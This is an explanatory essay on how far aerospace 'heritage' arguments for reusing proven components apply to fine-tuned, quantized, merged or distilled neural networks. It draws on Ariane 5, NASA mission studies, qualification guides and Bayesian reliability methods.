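# How far aerospace lessons about reusing proven components apply to trained neural networks

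## What is a heritage argument, and what does it mean to reuse a neural network?

A heritage argument is the inference that something will work in a new use because it, or a close predecessor, worked in an earlier one. The term comes from aerospace engineering, where a component's "heritage" is its record from earlier missions. Suppose a company is building a new rocket and wants to keep the flight computer from its old one. That computer has flown many times without a fault, and the engineers would like those flights to count as evidence, because developing and testing a new computer would take years. Another company has a chat model, a neural network that answers questions in text, which the public has used for a year with little trouble. The company trains the model further to work as a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs over many steps without a person approving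 each one. It would like the year of public use to count as evidence that the agent will work too.

Each case raises the question of how much of the old record still applies. Aerospace engineers have written a good deal about the rocket case, some of it after expensive failures such as the loss of the first Ariane 5 in 1996, which was caused by software reused from Ariane 4. It is unclear how far their answers apply to the coding agent, because training a network is very different from building a flight computer, and developers also modify networks in different ways.

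### Heritage, qualification and the three premises

Engineers use "heritage" to mean more than a component's flight history. *Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned*, by Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse, examines why several NASA planetary missions ran over budget. Its definition of heritage also includes the functions the component served, the environment it served in, and its physical, thermal and data interfaces with the rest of the spacecraft, along with the documents, the support equipment and the people who know the component from experience. On this definition, a component can lose heritage while in storage if its designers retire. Inheritance is the paper's separate term for the work of checking how much of the heritage applies to a new mission and fitting the component in.

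Heritage usually goes together with qualification, the formal verification by test, analysis or inspection that a design meets its requirements with some margin. In *Objective Reuse of Heritage Products*, an Aerospace Corporation guide for US space programs, Speece and Lewis (2013) reserve the term "heritage hardware" for products whose design has both passed qualification and flown. If a new item resembles a qualified one closely enough, engineers may apply the old item's qualification history to it instead of repeating every test, which is called qualification by similarity. In the ideal case, the new item has the same design, components, materials, processes and manufacturer as the old one, and operates in an identical environment. Speece and Lewis add that complex projects are unlikely to meet all of these conditions, and that the industry uses the word "heritage" anyway, for everything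 from a near-perfect match to almost no match.

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. The predecessor worked.
2. The successor is the same as the predecessor in the respects that matter.
3. The new use lies within the old one.

Therefore the successor will work in the new use. This is not a proof, because an item with a long record of success can still fail. Each premise can also be true to a greater or lesser degree. Much depends on the phrase "in the respects that matter", since somebody has to know which respects those are. Repainting the flight computer's case probably makes no difference, but changing the capacitor supplier might. "Within the old one" refers to the operating envelope, the range of conditions over which the item has been shown to work.

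The NASA missions include a problem with each premise. One project considered using a command system that was flying on a recently launched spacecraft. When the project was already in detailed design, that spacecraft had several unexplained anomalies, and the project had to send engineers to help investigate. The predecessor had not worked long enough to have much of a record. Another project claimed a high level of heritage for its propulsion system, then changed the design so much during development that an independent assessment found only a moderate level. A third planned to reuse a flown scientific instrument at a different planet. Analysis showed that the instrument needed significant changes to survive the higher radiation there, and the work used up all its spare schedule and almost all its spare budget.

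The planetary instrument's new use lay outside its old one, so the engineers modified the instrument. This fixed the problem with the third premise but created one with the second, because the modified instrument was less like the one that had flown. Barley and colleagues describe this as a general pattern and note that altered components typically do not get the rigorous review that a new design would. AI developers are in a similar position when they retrain a model, because they usually do so to use it for something new.

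A heritage argument can also do harm by changing how people behave. One team in the study inherited a mission-critical sensor circuit and believed that an inherited design was more reliable and needed less scrutiny than a new one. Its shortened reviews missed a design flaw, and the circuit failed in operation, causing a system-level failure. The team recovered the scientific data, at extra cost. The study still treats it as beyond dispute that flight-proven systems reduce risk, but it criticizes projects that assume the benefit before checking for it.

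All of this mostly concerns hardware. Speece and Lewis advise engineers to treat reused software as essentially new, and they think its past performance should count for little or nothing in the decision to reuse it. They reason that engineers can put hardware into a known state, such as a measured temperature, and establish with certainty how it performs there. A running program has no such fixed state, because its data keep changing, it interacts with people and other systems, and a new system brings new interactions. In their view, the team's understanding of the software is what counts. A trained network resembles software in that it is a file that runs on a computer, but no programmer wrote the file's contents.

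### What weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, puts the numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and ends with a probability for every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, meaning how many layers it has and which results feed into which. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) describes a pretrained model as a package of an architecture and learned weights. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) counts 596,049,920 weights in Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of Alibaba's smallest models, and the largest open models have trillions.

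Training begins with random weights. The computer runs a stretch of text through the network, compares the predicted next word with the real one, and measures the error. Then it calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and it moves each weight a little in the better direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

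The computer repeats this with fresh text a great many times. People choose the architecture, the text, the measure of error and the step size, but the procedure sets the individual weights. In a flight computer, an engineer chose each resistor's value for a reason, and a drawing records the choice, so an inspector can measure the part against the drawing. No such drawing exists for the three-hundred-millionth weight of a language model, and in general nobody can say what that weight is for.

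Weights have one advantage over hardware, which is that they can be copied exactly. Factories change their processes and materials over the years, so two parts with the same part number may differ slightly. Barley and colleagues mention reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. These have flown on hundreds of missions, but in recent projects some have failed early or arrived with workmanship problems.

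Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large, broad collection of text and produces the base model, which can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Later stages turn it into a product. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) lists them for the openly documented Olmo 3 models: midtraining, which generally uses more selected data; supervised fine-tuning on example answers; direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. More generally, fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, targeted set of data or tasks.

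During any of these stages, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026), for instance, studies checkpoints saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps of fine-tuning as two fine-tuned versions. They have the same architecture, parent and training data, but different weights. So a record of good performance applies, strictly speaking, to one checkpoint, though a product name may cover several.

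### Forms of reuse, from least change to most

*Reusing Deep Learning Models* (2024), a software engineering paper, distinguishes conceptual reuse (rebuilding a technique from the published literature), adaptation reuse (modifying a pretrained network for a particular task) and deployment reuse (converting a network so that it runs in a different environment). Adaptation is too broad a category for judging a heritage argument, because it covers both an afternoon's fine-tuning and months of retraining. It is more useful to go through the forms of reuse roughly in order of how much each one changes.

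The mildest form of reuse is to put the same weights into a new product. A developer might take a chat model, give it new written instructions and access to a command line, and sell it as a coding assistant. The network is identical, so any doubt is about whether the old use covered the conditions of the new one. For example, in a year of conversations, the chat model would have had few or no chances to delete somebody's files.

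The next kind of reuse is running the same model in compressed form or on other hardware. The usual method of compression is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The small Qwen model above uses 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 different values; a 4-bit version allows only 16, usually with a scaling factor for each group of weights. Every weight gets rounded, and the developer hopes the errors stay small. Even without compression, different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. In these cases the use may be exactly the same as before, but it is slightly uncertain whether the successor is still the same in the respects that matter.

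Fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Another method, which needs less computation, freezes the old weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, that works alongside them. The coding agent from the opening example is a fine-tuned model. Like the team with the planetary instrument, its developer has to worry about two premises, because both the weights and the job are different. Retraining may also alter behavior that the developer did not intend to change.

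In continued pretraining, the developer resumes broad training of an existing checkpoint on a large amount of new data, perhaps to add a language or recent knowledge, and then usually has to repeat the later stages of training as well. All the weights can change a lot, so it is harder to argue that the model is still the same than after a light fine-tune. The first premise is also a problem if the developer resumes from the base model but the public used the finished assistant. In that case the good record belongs to the assistant, and the new model shares its base model but does not descend from it.

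In merging, developers combine the weights of two or more models arithmetically. The simplest merge is a weighted average, taken separately at each position in the network:

merged weight = α × weight in model A + (1 − α) × weight in model B

where α is a number between 0 and 1. This requires models whose weights line up, which in practice mostly means models fine-tuned from the same base. Both parents may have excellent records, but the merged network is not the same as either of them, and nobody has used it before. It is unclear whose record the developer should cite, or whether two good records add up to anything. Hardware offers no close equivalent, since nobody makes a flight computer by averaging two others.

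Lastly, a developer can train a new model on an old one's outputs, a method called distillation. The old model answers many questions, and the new one learns to give similar answers. The new model takes no weights from the old one and may have a different architecture. Any similarity is in behavior, and the training encourages it only on the kinds of question the developer thought to ask. Researchers disagree on whether this counts as descent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it was made by training, quantizing or merging another model's weights, and explicitly excludes models that share only an architecture or code. According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, however, the "finetune" label on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, covers distillation as well as full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning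 from human feedback.

Developers also reuse much besides the weights, such as training data, training code and evaluations (the tests they run on a finished model). A company that trains its next model from scratch may well keep all three, which is closer to keeping a factory than to keeping a part. The old model's success is some evidence that the process works, but the new weights come from a new training run. Reusing evaluations makes the old and new models easy to compare, but if a test has a gap, both models' records have the same gap, and the claim that the predecessor worked is weaker than it looks.

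*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* traces 409 separate artifacts upstream of Olmo 3 Instruct, in chains up to eight steps long, and 465 upstream of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super. These counts are minimums because the method can only find what is publicly documented. Much of this material comes from other organizations. *Model Maps* (2026) charts the ancestry of a set of well-known models and finds that developers of open models still depend on closed ones, with Mistral 7B as the only exception.

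### How common reuse is

Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, according to *Spanner* (2026). More than 170,000 models on the site, or about one in twenty, build on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to figures from Hugging Face's fall report cited in 凤凰网's Chinese news story *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That number was more than 113,000 in March (Hugging Face, 2026). By the site's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, it was 151,448, with 180 to 210 new models arriving each day.

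Other counts are larger. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. The counts depend on what qualifies as a derivative, and figures from different sources are not reliable evidence of a trend.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) is probably the best source for each model's share of new work. It follows about 1,500 leading open language models and counts a derivative only if it names one of these as its base and has more than five downloads. It excludes copies that somebody has merely repackaged to run on a home computer. By February 2026, Qwen was the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in this data, and Meta's Llama for 11%. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with over 100 billion weights were fine-tuned, compressed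 or otherwise converted versions of Chinese ones, according to an account of the summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) maps 685,139 models and the links between them. Adapters are the most common form of reuse in the map, with 270,177 models, followed by 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. The map also contains 61,386 base models. These counts add up to more than the total, presumably because some models fall under two headings. Most models have few or no descendants, while a small number, including some as old as GPT-2 and BERT, have a disproportionate share.

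Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed the family tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. IBM's base model had 18 direct descendants, 13 quantized versions and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had descendants, but through them the tree reached five generations and 146 derivatives, many by developers outside IBM. About a third of the 1.86 million models in the paper's data had no model card, the document that describes a model's use, performance and risks. Fine-tuned models also tended to have shorter cards than their parents, with more templated and automatically generated text. Barley and colleagues count documents and experienced people as part of heritage, and someone who reuses a fifth-generation Granite model may have very little of either, even though its weights descend from IBM's.

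No comparable count exists for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *Model Maps* could trace these models only through what their developers have published, and found that a relatively high proportion of their upstream sources were unnamed.

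## What do aerospace engineers require before a past record counts?

Aerospace engineers accept a component's past record only under written conditions. These conditions come partly from failures in which a component had a good record that did not apply to its new use. The loss of the first Ariane 5 is probably the best known of these failures.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5, a new European launcher, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 and that served no purpose on Ariane 5.

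Ariane 5's main computer steered by swivelling the engine nozzles, which required constant data on which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The data came from an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running alongside it as a backup. The design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

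Part of the software was an alignment function, which works out before launch which direction is down and which is north. It assumes the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless once the rocket moves. On Ariane 4 the function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly in the rare event that it stopped in its last few seconds. A normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and the launch window might close in the meantime. The team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and no use for the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to make unnecessary changes to software that worked.

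One value in the alignment function depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it from a floating-point number, which can be very large, to an integer format with a much lower limit, and a value above that limit causes an error. The designers had analyzed the conversions, found seven variables that could cause such an error, and added protective code for four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one for horizontal velocity, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they believed these values could not get near the limit. This was correct for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 accelerates harder at the start and follows a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity builds up five times as fast.

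About thirty seconds after lift-off, the value in the backup unit went over the limit. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error, and it did. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned abruptly, aerodynamic forces broke it up, and the self-destruct system fired, as designed.

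The backup unit didn't help because it was a copy of the first and contained the same design error. Ariane's engineers had designed their error handling for random hardware failures, such as a chip breaking in one unit while the other keeps working. Both units' hardware was working, but the shared error shut them both down, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

A fairly ordinary test would have exposed the problem. The supplier had rigorously tested the unit for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. This could have been done on the ground, with simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. Simulations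 of complete flights could also have exposed the problem if they had included the real units, as originally planned, but in 1992 the project decided to simulate the units in software. Lions accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but still saw a definite risk in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

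The predecessor had worked and the successor was nearly identical to it, so the first two of the heritage argument's three premises held about as well as they ever do. The third was false because Ariane 5's trajectory lay outside Ariane 4's. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed this, since every one of them would have stayed below the limit. The safety margin depended on Ariane 4's trajectory as much as on the unit, so it did not carry over when the unit was reused on Ariane 5.

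The board's recommendations mostly deal with this gap. The board asked engineers to put trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, make every restriction on a unit's use explicit, and give the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code. It also preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best current methods show that it is correct, whereas Ariane's engineers had considered software correct until somebody showed a fault. According to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), the program planned to act on all the recommendations. It would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down after a fault, and run real trajectories through the unit's electronics.

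### Mars Observer

The unit reused on Ariane 5 had hardly changed. Mars Observer, a NASA spacecraft that lost contact with controllers in 1993, had trouble with both changed and unchanged equipment. The project planned to use inherited designs for many of its engineering subsystems. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995), the project modified many of these subsystems so extensively over more than eight years of development that they lost their heritage. Others kept their heritage but were designed for Earth orbit, and nobody requalified them for a three-year interplanetary mission.

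JPL's examples of badly checked inheritance include amplifier tubes in the radio transmitter that engineers had not fully qualified for the shock of explosive devices firing, and a propellant pressurization system that was not robust enough for a long mission. The spacecraft's fault-management software also included algorithms that came from a military weather satellite and that the team did not fully understand. JPL does not single out any of these as the cause of the loss.

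JPL's remedy was the inheritance review, a meeting at which people from outside the project compare the old use of a design with the new one. JPL's *Subsystem Inheritance Review* (1996) recommends holding it before or together with the preliminary design review, while the project can still choose something else. The main tool is a compliance matrix, in which reviewers compare each of the new project's requirements with the corresponding requirement for the inherited item and mark the differences. They also look at the item's past failures, how engineers resolved them, and any design changes since qualification or the last flight.

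JPL lists Mars Observer among the projects that used inheritance reviews, but holding a review seems not to have been enough, at least for some of its subsystems. Part of the lesson is to repeat the review whenever the mission changes significantly, which makes sense because the project kept changing for eight years.

### The decision gates, and the rule on modified products

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises US government space programs, turned such lessons into a formal procedure. Lewis and Speece (2010), in *Reuse of Hardware and Software Products*, set out six decision gates:

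1. Does the product have complete and valid qualification data?
2. If not, is it worth the time and money to complete them?
3. Is the product compatible with the new program's requirements? If so, the program can use it as it is.
4. If not, can the program relax its requirements to fit the product?
5. Can the unmodified product pass qualification to the new requirements?
6. Can engineers modify the product so that it meets them?

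If nothing works, the program rejects reuse. For software, mainly gates 3, 4 and 6 apply. An independent board reviews the technical decisions so that budget and schedule pressure does not decide them. Ariane 5's reference system should have failed at gate 3, but only if the requirements had included the trajectory. The guide warns that poorly defined requirements make this gate unreliable.

The guide's strictest rule, for gate 6, is that engineers must redesign, build and test a modified heritage product to the same standards as a completely new design. This is because modifications tend to interact with a design's existing features "in unpredictable ways that can escape high-fidelity analytical methods." Even if few problems escape, a program with many modified products may accumulate enough of them to be at significant risk.

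Such a change can be small. In one of the guide's cases, a US missile defense test called IFT-10, a subcontractor had removed a piece of insulating foam to make the system easier to monitor. The removal was related to excessive vibration, which broke a pin. Without the pin, a laser did not trigger the release of the interceptor, which failed to separate from its booster rocket. The subcontractor had classified the change as minor, so neither the prime contractor nor the customer reviewed it.

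The guide also identifies Genesis, a spacecraft that brought samples back to Earth in 2004, as a case of misplaced trust in an inherited sensor circuit. The circuit failed to trigger the capsule's first parachute, and the capsule tumbled and hit the ground in Utah. Barley and colleagues almost certainly mean Genesis when they describe an unnamed mission whose team gave an inherited circuit less scrutiny. Lewis and Speece think that holding the circuit to the standards for new hardware would likely have prevented the design error or exposed it during verification.

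A revised guide replaced this one two years later, but similar rules on modified products remained in use. *GSFC Risk Assessment Process for Inherited Items* (Lindsey, 2018) describes one at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Engineers there certify modified items and assess the impact of the changes as if the designs were new. They can skip requalification if they show that the earlier qualification is still valid after the changes.

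### When similarity is enough, and when to test again

Engineers can qualify a new unit by similarity, relying on an old unit's tests, but only under conditions so narrow that the practice mostly agrees with the rule of treating every modified product as new. *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines* (Welch, 2010), another Aerospace Corporation document, begins with conditions on the old unit. Engineers must have qualified that unit by testing it, not by similarity to a still older one. This prevents a long chain in which each unit resembles the one before but nobody has tested any since the first. The old unit must also have flown or have been representative of flight units, and it must have passed its functional tests after the environmental ones without needing a waiver for poor performance. Its drawings, specifications, test reports and failure history must be available.

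Next, engineers compare the two units in five respects:

- **Function and performance:** the units do similar jobs, and the old one met equal or higher requirements for performance and operating life.
- **Environment:** the old unit has been through conditions at least as severe, and for at least as long, as those planned for qualifying the new one.
- **Design:** the new unit is a minor variation, and the old unit's characteristics cover its own.
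- **Manufacturing:** the same manufacturer made both units in the same facility, with the same materials, tools and processes.
- **Testing:** the old unit's tests cover those required for the new one, in a sequence and configuration that fit the new use.

Replacing a part or material with an approved equivalent is generally acceptable. Adding or removing parts usually is not, particularly moving parts, glass, crystals, magnetic devices or anything that converts power. Welch adds that few units qualify entirely by similarity in practice. More often, engineers find some differences and test only those. Experts decide which differences matter, and an independent board checks their reasoning. IFT-10 supports having an independent board, because the people who judged the foam to be minor had also removed it.

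Similar rules apply when something changes after a unit has passed its tests. Welch lists five reasons to test again: a redesign, a change in manufacturing, a failed test, harsher expected conditions, and repair or refurbishment. A minor change to one simple manufacturing step generally does not require requalification, but moving the factory does, even if the manufacturer has not deliberately changed the process. Much of a process is never written down, so the manufacturer may have changed something without knowing it. A new test might detect that change, but an inspection of the documents would not.

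For harsher conditions there is a numerical rule. Engineers should requalify a unit if the margin has fallen below half of what it originally was:

remaining margin < ½ × original margin

Suppose engineers expected a maximum temperature of 50°C and tested the unit at 60°C, a margin of 10 degrees. If they later expect 54°C, 6 degrees remain and the old qualification stands. If they expect 56°C, only 4 degrees remain and the unit needs new tests. The new tests may cover only heat, because other results, such as those from vibration tests, are still valid.

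After a repair, how many of a unit's earlier tests still count depends largely on how the engineers reached the broken part. If they only had to unplug it, the surrounding hardware is probably undamaged, and a functional test can show whether the repair worked. Soldering or welding might harm something nearby. If they had to take much of the unit apart, most of the earlier tests are probably invalid, even if the repair itself was trivial.

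### The Heritage Readiness Level matrix

Decision makers also want a way to compare options, and to know what an engineer means by "high heritage". Speece (2010), in *Objective Criteria for Heritage Hardware Reuse*, introduced a scoring system called the Heritage Readiness Level. It covers five risk factors, each of which begins with a simple question:

- **Design:** will the design have to change?
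- **Performance:** are the performance requirements stricter?
- **Manufacturing:** will the manufacturing differ?
- **Environment:** will the conditions be more severe?
- **Program controls:** does the new program need stricter controls, which might make reuse impractical?

Reviewers then score each factor on four measures:

| Measure | Score 1 | Score 5 | Score 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the earlier use | Unavailable or unknown | Partly available | Completely available |
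| Definition of the new requirements | Undefined or unknown | Partly defined | Completely defined |
| Compliance with the new requirements | Non-compliant or unknown | Partly compliant | Completely compliant |
| Work needed before reuse | Extensive or unknown | Moderate | None |

The Heritage Readiness Level is the average of 20 scores, one for each combination of five factors and four measures, unless a program weights them. In the later guide by Speece and Lewis, a level of 9 means the item meets all requirements and needs only the routine acceptance tests. A 5 means it meets some requirements and needs a moderate amount of extra work, and a 1 means reuse has no apparent benefit. A quick assessment uses only the five broad factors, while the most detailed version breaks them into 177 criteria.

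A good feature of the matrix is that "unknown" gets the lowest score. A team cannot raise its result by failing to look something up. The averaging is harder to defend. Take an item that scores 9 on every measure for four factors and 1 on every measure for the fifth:

(16 × 9 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 7.4

On the guide's scale, 7 means that the item complies in most cases and needs minimal additional work. But this item fails one factor completely, and if that factor is environment, the failure may be enough to lose the mission. Clear requirements can also raise the score of an item with nothing else in its favor. In the guide's worked example, a propulsion valve scores 9 for how clear the new program's requirements on the manufacturing facility are and 1 on each of the other three measures, which averages to 3.

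Another problem with the first version was that it gave a 9 to any item that did not apply. The later guide leaves such items out of the average. It also advises programs to record low individual scores in their risk management, so those that follow it should look beyond the average, though people are still likely to quote the overall score in meetings.

One could score a trained model the same way, but Speece and Lewis restrict the matrix to hardware because they give little weight to software's past performance.

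### Service history for software

European guidance gives software's past record somewhat more weight. ECSS, a body in which ESA, national space agencies and industry associations write common standards, published *Reuse of existing software* in 2011. The document calls the record of a program's use its product service history, and compares it to testing in which nobody chose the test runs. Real use may cover many situations, but only those that happened to come up, so it may miss a dangerous one.

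The history counts only if the software was under configuration management, meaning that the supplier tracked every version and change, because an uncontrolled change can invalidate the whole history. Users must have had an effective way to report problems, or a low number of reports might only mean that nobody was collecting them. The supplier must define what counts as a failure and give the hours of operation, the modes of use and the number of copies in service, so that engineers can calculate a failure rate. How far that rate supports a prediction is a separate statistical question. The old and new environments must be comparable. The history deserves more credit if the software's old job was at least as critical as its new one.

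ECSS also requires the supplier to list every component that has never run in normal operation and to plan extra checks for it, because hours of trouble-free operation are no evidence about code that did not run during them. The Ariane 5 code that shut down the processor might have belonged on such a list, since the error that triggered it had never occurred on an Ariane 4 flight.

A case in Lewis and Speece shows why engineers need to track versions and problems. Seven missions used flight software that descended from one original program. The original team discovered that a protection routine could detect a task that had stopped working but did not restart it. The team fixed its own copy but did not notify two of the missions that had already adopted the software. Later missions got the fix only if they copied a corrected version or heard about the problem informally. Two of the seven missions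 flew without the fix, and one of those two nearly failed.

According to ECSS, a good history can raise confidence that the software is dependable, but engineers still have to demonstrate safety separately for each whole system. The history cannot show that the original developers followed a sound process, and it may be weaker evidence than it first appears because old and new uses are hard to compare. This is close to the American position. The two guides disagree about whether to give some credit or almost none, but both expect engineers to test the reused software in the new system.

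### What heritage cost NASA

Spectacular failures are easier to find than evidence of what usually happens when a project relies on heritage. The study by Barley and colleagues is useful because it examined the costs of NASA's Discovery and New Frontiers programs, which fund small and medium planetary missions. Teams compete for these missions under a cost cap, which at the time was $425 million for Discovery and $700 million for New Frontiers. A proposal that cites heritage looks cheaper and safer, so teams have a motive to be optimistic about heritage.

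The study examined five recent missions. In four of them, optimistic assumptions about inherited equipment or the readiness of new technology raised costs or delayed the schedule. Costs for the five missions grew by 31% on average and by 50% in the worst case, compared with an average of about 2% for the programs' early missions.

The difference between 31% and 2% does not measure what heritage costs, because NASA chose the five missions for having run over budget, new technology caused part of the growth, and the study found other causes as well. The individual cases are better evidence. One project claimed heritage for avionics that another project was still developing, so it planned less engineering work of its own. It then ran into unexpected design changes late in development and launched a year late. Another project had to wait for experienced engineers who were still busy with a delayed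 mission.

The study also found that, in general, the projects' reviews caught the technical problems before they could harm the missions. One exception was the failed sensor circuit, where the team had cut its reviews short. So a team that checks an inherited component properly will probably find its problems, but often too late to save the money that reuse was meant to save. Barley and colleagues conclude that missions rarely get the full reduction in cost and risk that heritage could offer. They recommend doing the critical analyses earlier and setting aside reserves for the remaining risks.

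Too much checking can also draw effort away from the real risks. Lindsey says this could happen with the fixed checkpoints that Goddard used to rely on to keep out unknowns. Goddard's newer process requires fewer checks on an unmodified product from a proven supplier. In some cases, including reaction wheels and a drive for solar panels, the engineers accepted a commercial product as a black box, subject to a full functional test, without re-examining how the supplier designs and builds it. This is a real heritage argument, because a good record replaced work that the engineers would otherwise have done. They still looked at the parts inside, however. For one set of wheels, they asked whether any components came from production batches that had caused problems elsewhere.

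### What the rules presuppose

Engineers can apply these rules only if they have the right information. The compliance matrix needs written requirements for both the old use and the new one. The similarity criteria need drawings, parts lists, test reports and somebody who can interpret them. Even in aerospace, this information is sometimes missing or wrong. Lewis and Speece describe a program that planned to reuse a set of electronics boards with little work, but found so many handwritten corrections on the designs that it could not use them. In another program, an engineer found that a design change improved performance on a test model, but the same change made performance worse on the flight hardware. One part in the model was slightly different from the flight version. The original designer had judged the difference insignificant more than ten years earlier, and the engineer who inherited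 the model did not know about it.

To apply these rules, engineers also need to know the component's original margin. They can check whether half of it is left only if the old and new uses can be measured on the same scale, such as degrees or decibels. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was on such a scale, and engineers could have calculated before the flight that it would exceed the limit. It is much less obvious what scale would measure how much a coding agent's work differs from a year of chat.

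Finally, engineers need to know how far a change extends. When they know that only the temperature has changed, they repeat only the heat tests. They trust a repair more if the part unplugs, because they know what they touched. When they cannot tell how far a change extends, as with a relocated factory, the rules require them to qualify the unit again. After fine-tuning a network, a developer can list exactly how each weight changed, but the list does not show which behaviors changed or which old test results still hold.

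## How much can one version's record say about the next?

European guidance gives some credit to the past record of reused software and American guidance gives almost none, but neither includes a method for calculating how much to give. Statisticians who study safety-critical software can calculate this under certain assumptions, and *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, is one example. Much of the later work is about self-driving cars, which rely on trained networks, change often and must have very few accidents.

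### A system that does not change

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability on every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. If the failure rate is p, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p

If a system completes n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

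Estimating the rate of a rare event takes a very long record. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and RAND Corporation researchers calculated that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse.

The rule applies only while the failure rate stays the same. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that the generally recommended methods assume any change in the system or its use invalidates the earlier evidence. Under that assumption, a developer who retrains a model would have to start again from zero. This seems wasteful, because the old version may have years of use behind it, and any test of the new version before release will be much smaller. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou,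 Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that assessors often go to extremes, either reusing the old record in full or discarding it.

### The worst prior an assessor can defend

To give the old record partial credit, the assessor has to combine the trial results with a judgment about how the two versions compare. Bayesian inference is the standard way to do this. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. But when failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anybody can justify a complete one. An assessor might have good reasons to be 90% confident that the rate is below some value, but no good reason to choose a particular way of spreading the probability above and below that value.

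Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, introduced in 2011, asks only for the part that the assessor can defend. Infinitely many priors fit such a partial statement. The method finds the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the trials, and reports that confidence. For an unchanged system it needs three numbers:

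- **p** is the failure rate that the assessor has to show.
- **ε** is the engineering goal, a stricter rate that the developers aimed for.
- **θ** is the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that the system meets the engineering goal.

If the trials produce no failures, the worst prior has only two possibilities. With probability θ the failure rate is exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. Otherwise it is just above p. A system that misses the requirement by a hair is the hardest kind of bad system to catch, because it fails so seldom. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is

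θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to the RAND example. They assumed the developers had aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and the assessor was 90% confident they had succeeded. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers then takes 69 million fatality-free miles, compared with 275 million under the classical test. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes 476 million, so the method can also be stricter than the classical test.

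The saving comes entirely from θ, so the assessor needs a good reason for the value chosen. Zhao and colleagues suggest a relatively simple safety subsystem that does not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer whose product is little more than a language model would probably find a θ of 90% hard to defend.

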